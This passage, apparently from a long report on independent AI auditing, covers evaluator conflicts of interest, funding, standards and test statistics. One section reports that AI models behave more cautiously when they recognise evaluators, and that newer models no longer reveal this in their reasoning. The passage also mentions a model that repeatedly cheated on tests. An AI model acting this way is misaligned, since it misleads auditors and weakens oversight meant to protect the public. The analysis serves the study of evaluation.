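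Two honest evaluators could agree and still be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to conclude much from results beyond the settings in which researchers tested a model. Gujarat had a similar problem because plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run cleaner that day. The colleges avoided this by visiting unannounced, but it is harder to surprise a model that can recognise a test.

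Gujarat also had a regulator that could require audits and shut plants down. Under the voluntary White House Accord, a developer could refuse an auditor it did not like. Accurate reports changed what the dirtiest plants did, but if nobody punishes developers for bad findings, such reports may not change their behavior.

The pool of evaluators to assign is also much smaller. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified for the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the main nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier models. These organisations specialise, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to test a model for deceptive behaviour.

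These differences limit how much of Gujarat's system anyone could copy, but the incentives that affected the auditors there could still affect AI evaluators.

### Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies

Much richer auditors have faced the same conflict. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Early the next year its partners discussed whether to drop Enron, whose accounting they considered risky. One partner noted in a record of the meeting that fees could reach $100 million a year, and the firm kept the client. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who had objected to its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

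Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

The model seems to fail here. Andersen had annual revenue of about $9 billion, and even a 1 per cent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $90 million, compared with $50 million for an even chance of losing $100 million in fees. A firm concerned only with its own survival should have confronted Enron. But the partners who served Enron owed much of their standing to that one client, while most of the 85,000 employees who stood to lose their jobs had never worked on its accounts. The calculation should therefore use the V and L of the person who signs the report, which can be very different from the firm's.

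Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they may sell to clients. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues could not find any enacted reform, in any industry, that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

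Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the sellers of the bonds usually pay the agencies. Before 2008 a bank selling mortgage bonds could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and pay only the one it picked. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall, as did many investors who earned no fees from the ratings, so conflicts of interest were not the only cause.

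Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that more convincingly separate the effect of the conflict of interest from honest error. One compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings widened when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other study found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

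In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge in advance, which made it harder for a bank to withhold payment over a disappointing rating. But the bank could still choose another agency next time. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fears that AI audits will repeat the mistake, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. CNA reported that experts raised a similar worry with Reuters about Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies choose their own reviewers.

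### How AI evaluators are funded

Many of the best-known AI evaluators are nonprofits. METR, for example, is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

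METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face hack, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. In its report on the hack, METR estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth. It depended on OpenAI's generosity to do the work at that scale.

Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for work by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, citing the work's urgency, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

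Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that one evaluation contract hardly makes it dependent on Anthropic. But the two companies also have a partnership to help other businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so Accenture could lose more than the evaluation fee if its report is harsh.

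Evaluators who used to work at developers can find it difficult to get rid of their equity. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes has written that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but the company allowed sales only occasionally and would not let her donate them. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80 per cent of her OpenAI equity.

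The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations set up in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1 that includes rules on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in it. The standard covers evaluation staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who have just left or are discussing a job. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

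Two of Bak-Coleman's examples involve METR. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks but could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's evaluation report on OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job.

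A third example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not disqualify Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but Anthropic might prefer that Goodfire find faults in OpenAI's models.

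### Soft pressure

People complain that evaluators hold back without being asked, though few claim that developers order them to change their findings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote bills on AI auditing, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors also have to ask whether their business will dry up after an unfavourable report.

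METR admitted to something close to this in its Frontier Risk Report, saying that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. For example, it offered developers a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without publicity, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions.

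The investigators of the Hugging Face hack gave a less selfish reason for caution. They worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They said this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Their worry was reasonable, because developers could refuse all such investigations. But the public still gets a milder report, even when the evaluator is worried about everyone's access and not just her own.

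### The charge of effective altruism

Some critics think money is only part of the problem, because the evaluators belong to the same social world as the developers. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. METR, for example, gets some of its money through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR's public account of its funding rules covers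 AI companies and their employees but does not mention investors.

Some evaluators also have personal ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

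The charge combines two opposing worries. Friendship and shared donors might make evaluators too gentle with developers, while shared beliefs might make them too quick to see catastrophe, or not interested enough in harms such as discrimination. Both could perhaps happen at once, if an evaluator were alarmed about AI in general but trusted one developer to be more careful than the rest.

AI companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to judge their models. They have a point, since Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, and barring everyone with friends at a developer would exclude many of the people who can understand the evidence. Companies outside the movement, such as Accenture, may have larger commercial ties instead.

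METR has also published findings unflattering to the companies whose models it tests, including that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argued that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting AI regulations passed, which would be surprising if the industry had captured the field.

The ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong, and critics know about several of them only because METR disclosed them. Bak-Coleman replies that independence also depends on whether outsiders can trust it. He asks how people would feel about an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" that checked BP and Shell with money from a charity linked to the oil industry. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust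 the assessment materially less. Many reasonable people would trust a report on OpenAI less if they knew that its author's husband had joined an OpenAI board, even if he joined after the work was finished. METR could deal with cases like this and continue evaluating by keeping particular people off particular jobs and adding reviewers from outside its circle.

### The September letter

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on how developers should treat embedded evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed it by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Joy Buolamwini, best known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial analysis software. The range of signatories makes the letter harder to dismiss as the work of one movement, although several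 evaluators who signed it could gain business from its demands.

The letter makes five demands of developers:

1. Use evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs. They should have no other significant business with frontier developers, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control.
2. Embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
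3. Let evaluators be open about their methods, findings and terms, and talk directly to the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and only protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and arrange funding that would continue after such conclusions.
5. Give evaluators the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

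A developer could meet every demand in the letter and still choose and pay its evaluators. The ban on other business and the promise of continued funding would reduce V, and having several evaluators work side by side would raise q. But p would still depend largely on the developer's restraint, because the letter does not say who should decide which evaluators are rehired.

### Comparing the remedies

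Pooled funding has the widest support, including from Anthropic and Siegel-Singh. Developers could pay a levy into a fund run by a regulator or an independent body, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. But the conflict of interest would remain if each developer still picked its own auditor. Auditors known for being harsh would lose work and fees, as they would if developers paid them directly, unless the fund guaranteed their income. If an industry association ran the fund, developers would also collectively control the money.

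Having the state assign auditors comes closest to the Gujarat trial. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license private verifiers. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on developers for revenue and start approving whatever they saw. California recently passed laws on verification standards and a registry of AI auditors, but a registry alone would still let the company choose its auditor. The state would need the power to assign an auditor and make the company give them access. A government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals might also choose a lenient auditor. Choosing at random from a long enough list of qualified organisations would make this harder.

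Bans on other services and cooling-off periods are easier to adopt, and accountancy already has both. In the worked example, the auditor would stay silent even with both in place, since reporting would still cost her $600,000 and silence $500,000. A long cooling-off period would also worsen the field's shortage of people. A compromise would be to bar former employees from evaluating their old company for a few years but let them evaluate others, provided they had sold their shares.

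An insurer that has to pay for the damage a model causes wants an accurate estimate of the risk, so it has good reason to replace a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model yet because there is little evidence. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers paid for audits. Insurers also care only about losses they cover. A rejected job applicant who never learns that software discriminated against her will not make a claim, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer before it could pay. Some insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

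A company could hire several evaluators without a new law. Each would know that the others might report what it left out. This only works if they examine the same things. OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, so Transluce is unlikely to catch something that Apollo omits about the training run. They would also need equal access, or the company could dismiss a critical evaluator for not having seen everything. If one company picks them all, they may all fear not being invited back. Gujarat avoided this by using engineering colleges that were never allowed to audit the plants they checked, so they had no future business to lose. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the same for AI by repeating a random fifth of the evaluators' tests, at least for claims that a second team can test.

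A developer could copy more of the Gujarat system without waiting for legislation. It could put several years of funding in advance into a fund it does not control and let the fund choose the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding as a long-term aim, but it still chooses its own evaluators.

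## What auditors measure against, and who writes the standard

Even an evaluator free from developer pressure needs something to measure a developer against. She can check whether the company does what it says, or judge whether what it says is good enough. A company can do everything it says and still fall short of any sensible standard.

Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will refuse at least 80 per cent of requests for help breaking into other people's computers. An auditor sends it thousands of requests and finds that it refuses 88 per cent, so the developer has kept its promise. But if each request has a 12 per cent chance of getting through, a criminal who makes eight attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor who only checks the developer's claims would still have to report no problem.

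Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Auditors would also be free to define their own metrics instead of validating the ones the company picked. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's tests and claims, and may also add independent methods and expertise. Confirmation is easier for a developer to accept because its own method stays in place.

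The companies also heavily influence the standards on Brundage's list. A developer writes its own policies, California's law lets each developer choose its thresholds, and best practice in a young industry is mostly what the leading companies already do.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is about as thorough as claim-checking can be. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees to find out whether Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. It compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other records, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which nobody could have discovered from the public report alone.

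METR had to use Anthropic's own standards. Its main estimate is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the scores come from Anthropic's version of an existing index of AI capabilities. Anthropic's safety framework also contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and the framework, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides what it means, so Cotra's reading does not bind the company.

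### What 300 clean tests prove

Even a precise claim depends on choices that an auditor may not have made. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, deletes users' files without permission in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. An auditor gives the agent 300 tasks, and it deletes no files without permission.

If the agent's true failure rate is p, and the tasks are independent of one another, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce such a clean run. By convention, she rules out any rate that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time, so she solves

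(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor runs 300 tasks and finds no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent, which is just low enough to support a developer's claim of at most one failure in 100 tasks. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000, she would need 30,000 tasks without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and she would have to run more tasks before she could confirm the original claim.

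She can't tell from the calculation whether 1 per cent is acceptable. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a 1 per cent failure rate means 10,000 unwanted deletions. Even a rate of one in 10,000 may be too high if an attacker wants the failure, since 30,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

The figure could also mislead if the developer chose the tasks. Perhaps only six of the 300 involve a nearly full disk, which is when an agent is most likely to delete things. Even if the agent passes all six, its failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 39 per cent. If a fifth of real customers have nearly full disks, the overall rate could be close to 8 per cent. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the context of use, because a test that represents typical users may tell us little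 about experts or criminals.

The developer may also have defined failure narrowly. If it counted only deleted files, the auditor might check the records and find that the agent had overwritten five files with blank ones. Customers would lose their work either way, so that is five failures in 300, or 1.7 per cent.

Auditors also need to know how many tests the developer ran. An agent that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If the developer runs 20 batches of 300, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, and it could publish only that one. An auditor can't detect this from the published batch alone, so she needs the records of the other 19.

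The tasks in an evaluation may not be independent. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that an AI system can respond differently to the same input because of its version, its settings or chance. Repeating a task is therefore worthwhile, but auditors learn much less about how a system handles unfamiliar tasks from 30 tasks repeated ten times each than from 300 different ones. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variation to the result.

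### The standards on offer

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the developer's criteria can turn to published standards, though these cover different things.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets conditions for the evaluator, so an evaluation can meet them whether the model is safe or dangerous. Bak-Coleman criticizes gaps in its rules on conflicts of interest, and also complains that about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work and that it ignores the large literature on such conflicts in other fields. The standard's question about current employment doesn't cover a researcher who consulted for OpenAI, contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. The forum's chair works at Transluce, according to NPR. Professions normally write their own rules, but evaluators have an interest in lenient rules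 for themselves, just as developers do in lenient rules for AI.

ISO 42001, written by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers a company's AI management system, meaning how the company organises its work on AI. Accredited bodies certify companies against it. The standard does not cover how an AI agent behaves, as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. A certified company could still release a bad product. Another ISO/IEC document, on evaluating the quality of AI systems, sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system, according to the AI Standards Hub.

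The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends considering the social setting in which people use a system, involving those it affects, and making it normal to reconsider a product early on. But it is voluntary, and companies cannot get a certificate for following it. NIST is also drafting a standard for testing AI, but it does not expect the draft to prescribe detailed methods because they are changing so fast. Once the draft enters the international process, NIST will have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor.

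Developers have been quick to help write the standard. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, asked for an appendix on the most advanced models and offered its own reports, including one on setting risk thresholds, as a record of current practice. The companies know more about these models than anybody else, so NIST should not ignore them, but a standard that codifies what they already do will seldom require them to do more.

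Accountants and insurers are also writing standards. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the criteria for SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant assesses a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that a draft revision would direct auditors' attention to AI matters such as model monitoring, prompt manipulation and training data. If approved, the revision would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027.

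In October 2026 the AICPA began pairing SOC 2 reports with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. The partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025, with more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and effects on society. AIUC attacks each agent with thousands of test scenarios and repeats them every quarter, while an accounting or assurance firm examines the company's evidence. This is closer to testing the product than anything in ISO 42001 or SOC 2.

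Zeltser considers AIUC-1 useful evidence but identifies several weaknesses. AIUC does not define "AI agent", so a company decides which of its systems to submit. A company can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Its founders reply that AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused damage, which is a fair point about insured losses.

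AIUC takes advice from a consortium of more than 250 security leaders at large companies. The accounting firm KPMG is joining it after getting one of its own AI systems certified. Its members are well placed to say what worries companies that buy AI agents, but a person whom an agent wrongly refuses a loan has different worries and apparently isn't represented in the consortium.

| Standard | Who wrote it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
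|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | An association of evaluators | The evaluator's independence and disclosures | How safe the AI system has to be |
| ISO 42001 | International standards bodies | How a company manages its work on AI | How the product behaves |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A US government agency | Advice on identifying and managing risks | Any certificate or duty to comply |
| SOC 2 | The American accountants' professional body | Controls over information systems | Risks specific to AI agents, at least until the revision |
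| AIUC-1 | A company that insures AI agents | Tests and controls for a particular agent | Any agent the company does not submit |

Governments also issue guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) advises outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. One of the network's stated aims is to "support confident adoption" of AI, which may make it awkward for the network to publish a standard that popular products fail.

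Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few resources for evaluating AI address both how a company builds a system and what the system does, and that few offer evidence that they work in practice. A company could earn several certificates based on these resources without anyone having decided how often its product is allowed to fail.

### When the model recognises the test

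Even with a good standard, an auditor may get misleading results, because AI models can behave differently under test. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person asking appeared to work for an AI developer. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so evaluators have a harder time spotting the change in behaviour.

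This undermines the calculation based on the 300 clean tasks, which assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 30 of the 300 tasks give the auditor evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. She could compensate by running 3,000 tasks, but only if she knew that the agent recognised nine in ten, and no number of tasks would be enough if it recognised every test.

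Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. An auditor could do this by reading records of real use, if the developer shared them and customers' privacy allowed it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't help anticipate new problems. He is right about rare disasters, because an auditor can't wait for a model to help with a real attack. Auditors will probably need both samples of real use and tests designed to find such dangers, and a large gap between the results would be a warning.

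Steinhardt admitted that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. A standard that requires a model to pass certain tests is therefore vulnerable, because if developers train models against the tests, deliberately or not, the models may learn to recognize tests.

### AI agents that read the evidence

Auditors increasingly use AI, as the investigators of the Hugging Face hack did despite their doubts about the AI's judgement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. Accounting firms can already buy AI agents that do audit work, and one seller, Fieldguide (2026), has had its agents certified under AIUC-1.

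The certificate may reassure an accounting firm that an attacker can't easily hijack the agents, but the firm also needs to know how often they overlook the one document that matters. To estimate this, an auditor could draw 300 documents at random from those the agents marked as harmless and read them herself. If she finds no mistakes, she can be 95 per cent confident that the agents were wrong about fewer than 1 per cent. In an archive of a million documents, that could still be nearly 10,000 mistakes. She could also plant some incriminating documents in the archive and count how many the agents find, although real evidence may be harder to recognise than anything she invents.

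Another difficulty arises when an auditor uses a developer's own model to audit that developer. METR says that AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A model from the company under audit might share the blind spots of the system it examines, or treat as normal a practice that an outsider would question. An auditor can reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with a rival developer's model and reading the cases where the two models' results differ. But models from different companies may well make some of the same mistakes, so people still have to read enough of the evidence to check for shared errors.

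### The case against auditing

Some critics think better instruments would not solve the main problem. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, argued that auditing was becoming the main policy response to harmful AI before anyone had settled what to audit for. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires audits of large online platforms for risks to fundamental rights. Such a broad requirement could allow a thorough inquiry, but it also lets an auditor concentrate on whatever threatens the company least. The law had not specified any methods, so the consultancy Deloitte proposed using its own. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audited HireVue, said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse for any template.

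AI Now also objects that audits reduce ethics to what auditors can count. Most work on bias measures how a system performs in laboratory-like conditions. The hiring software in the opening example could select women at 84 per cent of the men's rate and pass, but an auditor could not tell from this figure whether recruiters simply accept the software's recommendations, or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. The people who choose the measure also make a value judgement that readers cannot see in the resulting number.

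Reformers often suggest involving the people a system affects. AI Now thinks that in practice this leaves the work of finding faults to those with the least time and money, and then lets a company present a consultation as democratic control. Warehouse workers might spend weeks describing what a monitoring system does to them without getting any say over whether their employer uses it.

*The Audit Society* (1997), a book by the accounting scholar Michael Power that AI Now cites, makes a broader argument that fits ISO 42001 rather well. Power argued that as auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself, and organisations changed what they did to make it easier to audit. The result often reassured the public without much evidence that anything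 had improved.

The reassurance an audit provides has commercial value, which tempts companies to engage in audit washing, or using a weak or narrow audit to make a product look safer or fairer than the audit shows. Critics accused HireVue of doing this. Desai, whose firm sells audits, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement when an audit leaves out major risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

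Supporters of auditing count some of this protection as a benefit. Brundage and colleagues say audits can help businesses that adopt AI show they took reasonable care if they are later accused of negligence. A business that relied in good faith on a rigorous audit may deserve that protection. But a lenient audit could offer much the same defence more cheaply, and the injured person would then have to prove that the audit was poor.

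AI Now also shares the objection, raised earlier by Ochigame and by Greene and colleagues, that a favourable audit can entrench a product that should not exist. It prefers firm legal limits on what companies may do.

### The auditors' reply

Supporters of auditing accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues list the risk of audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the field's most urgent problems. They say that auditing should complement regulation rather than replace it, and that it needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them. The company-wide audits they propose would also partly answer the complaint about narrow technical tests.

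Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. AI Now credits uninvited audits, including ProPublica's, with a pivotal role in rallying opposition to harmful systems. An audit can therefore help people who want to abolish a system, provided someone other than its maker chooses the question.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the auditing firm BABL AI, points out that accountants already have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for checking things other than financial statements. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for a system, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the audit (which can be a regulator) and the practitioner who carries it out. BABL AI thinks the profession has its procedures and mainly lacks the right criteria to apply to AI.

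I don't expect this to reassure the critics, because they don't trust companies or auditors to choose the criteria. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. AI Now speaks well of some inspections, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms and the British privacy regulator's investigation of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. These were in effect audits, with a public body supplying the criteria. In each case the regulator checked whether the company had broken a clearly stated rule, and it could also weigh other evidence, such as testimony from executives.

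For the coding agent, a legislator or regulator could define an unwanted deletion, set the highest acceptable rate and require test cases drawn from real use, but leave the technique to the auditor. People who had lost files could help write the definition, which would be a better use of their time than looking for faults. This approach also suits discrimination in hiring, where the four-fifths rule is already a rough version of it. It doesn't yet suit the danger that a model might escape human control, because nobody knows which test result should count as safe. A fixed pass mark for that danger could give developers an easy target, so auditors would do better to publish what they tested, what they could not test and how much they disagree.

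## Who reads the findings, and what follows from them

A contracted auditor seldom decides alone what the public will learn. She gives her findings to the company that hired her, and several people there can block their release.

### From the auditor to the public

Suppose the auditor in the opening example reports that the hiring software selects women at 76 per cent of the rate for men. Her first reader is probably the manager who ordered the audit, who may also be responsible for the product's sales. He can have the software fixed, ask for another test on different data, or do nothing. The company's lawyers may try to keep the report confidential as part of their legal advice. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their bias audits with outside counsel, to find and fix gaps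 before a regulator finds them. Such a review may well get faults fixed, but outsiders would not learn about them.

The board can overrule the manager if it hears about the problem. Directors mostly see what management sends them, so it matters that the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter asked for evaluators to have direct contact with the board. A regulator can order a fix only if the law gives it that power and somebody tells it about the finding. The public usually sees the findings last, and the company may be able to cut text before then, as OpenAI can with its assessors' reports.

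A company can also avoid a finding by not looking for one. Liz O'Sullivan, who by 2022 ran an auditing firm called Parity, said that many legal teams believed a company had some protection if it did not know how much its models discriminated. An internal audit lead at a social media company had heard from companies that if they investigated their data, they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

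### What auditors say happens to their advice

Both interviews come from *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the main survey of the field, which is now more than four years old. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations who audited algorithms or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leaders in the field, then sent an anonymous questionnaire to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who answered, 56 had taken part in an audit. Most of the others were researchers or campaigners.

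The survey asked auditors what they needed and did not get, and 43 answered.

| What the auditor lacked | Auditors, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time | 28 (65%) |
| Power to require changes before release | 23 (53%) |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 22 (51%) |
| Reports of harm after release | 18 (42%) |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 17 (40%) |
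| Ability to publish a report | 16 (37%) |
| Ability to write an internal report | 16 (37%) |
| Contact with people who use the system or are subject to it | 15 (35%) |
| The system's technical inputs | 15 (35%) |
| Contact with the people who built or deployed it | 10 (23%) |

The three most common complaints are about what happens after the audit. Four in five auditors also said they had recommended changes that nobody made. That figure doesn't show how often advice is ignored, because an auditor who had one of 50 recommendations ignored counts the same as one who had all of them ignored. Some of the ignored advice may also have been bad.

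Few of the findings had reached the public. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and only four to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA said she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her if she did. Yet every individual whom more than one respondent named as among the best auditors had published at least one audit, so publishing seems to help an auditor's standing with colleagues, if not with clients.

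About 95 per cent of respondents thought the law should require audits, and 82 per cent thought it should require some disclosure of the results. Forty-two per cent wanted the full code, methods and outcomes released, while 39 per cent wanted only the key metrics.

The sample was not random, and people who feel strongly about auditing may have been more likely to answer. Even in a random sample of 43, a result of 65 per cent could mean anything from half to four-fifths of all auditors. Ninety respondents worked in the United States, 18 in the EU, 16 in Britain, and one each in Africa, Asia and South America. Costanza-Chock and colleagues wrote to people only in English and concentrated on professional auditors, so they largely missed communities that run their own audits. The survey also predates ChatGPT and most of today's safety evaluators. Later interviews cover only firms that audit hiring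 software under a New York City law meant to make audits public.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

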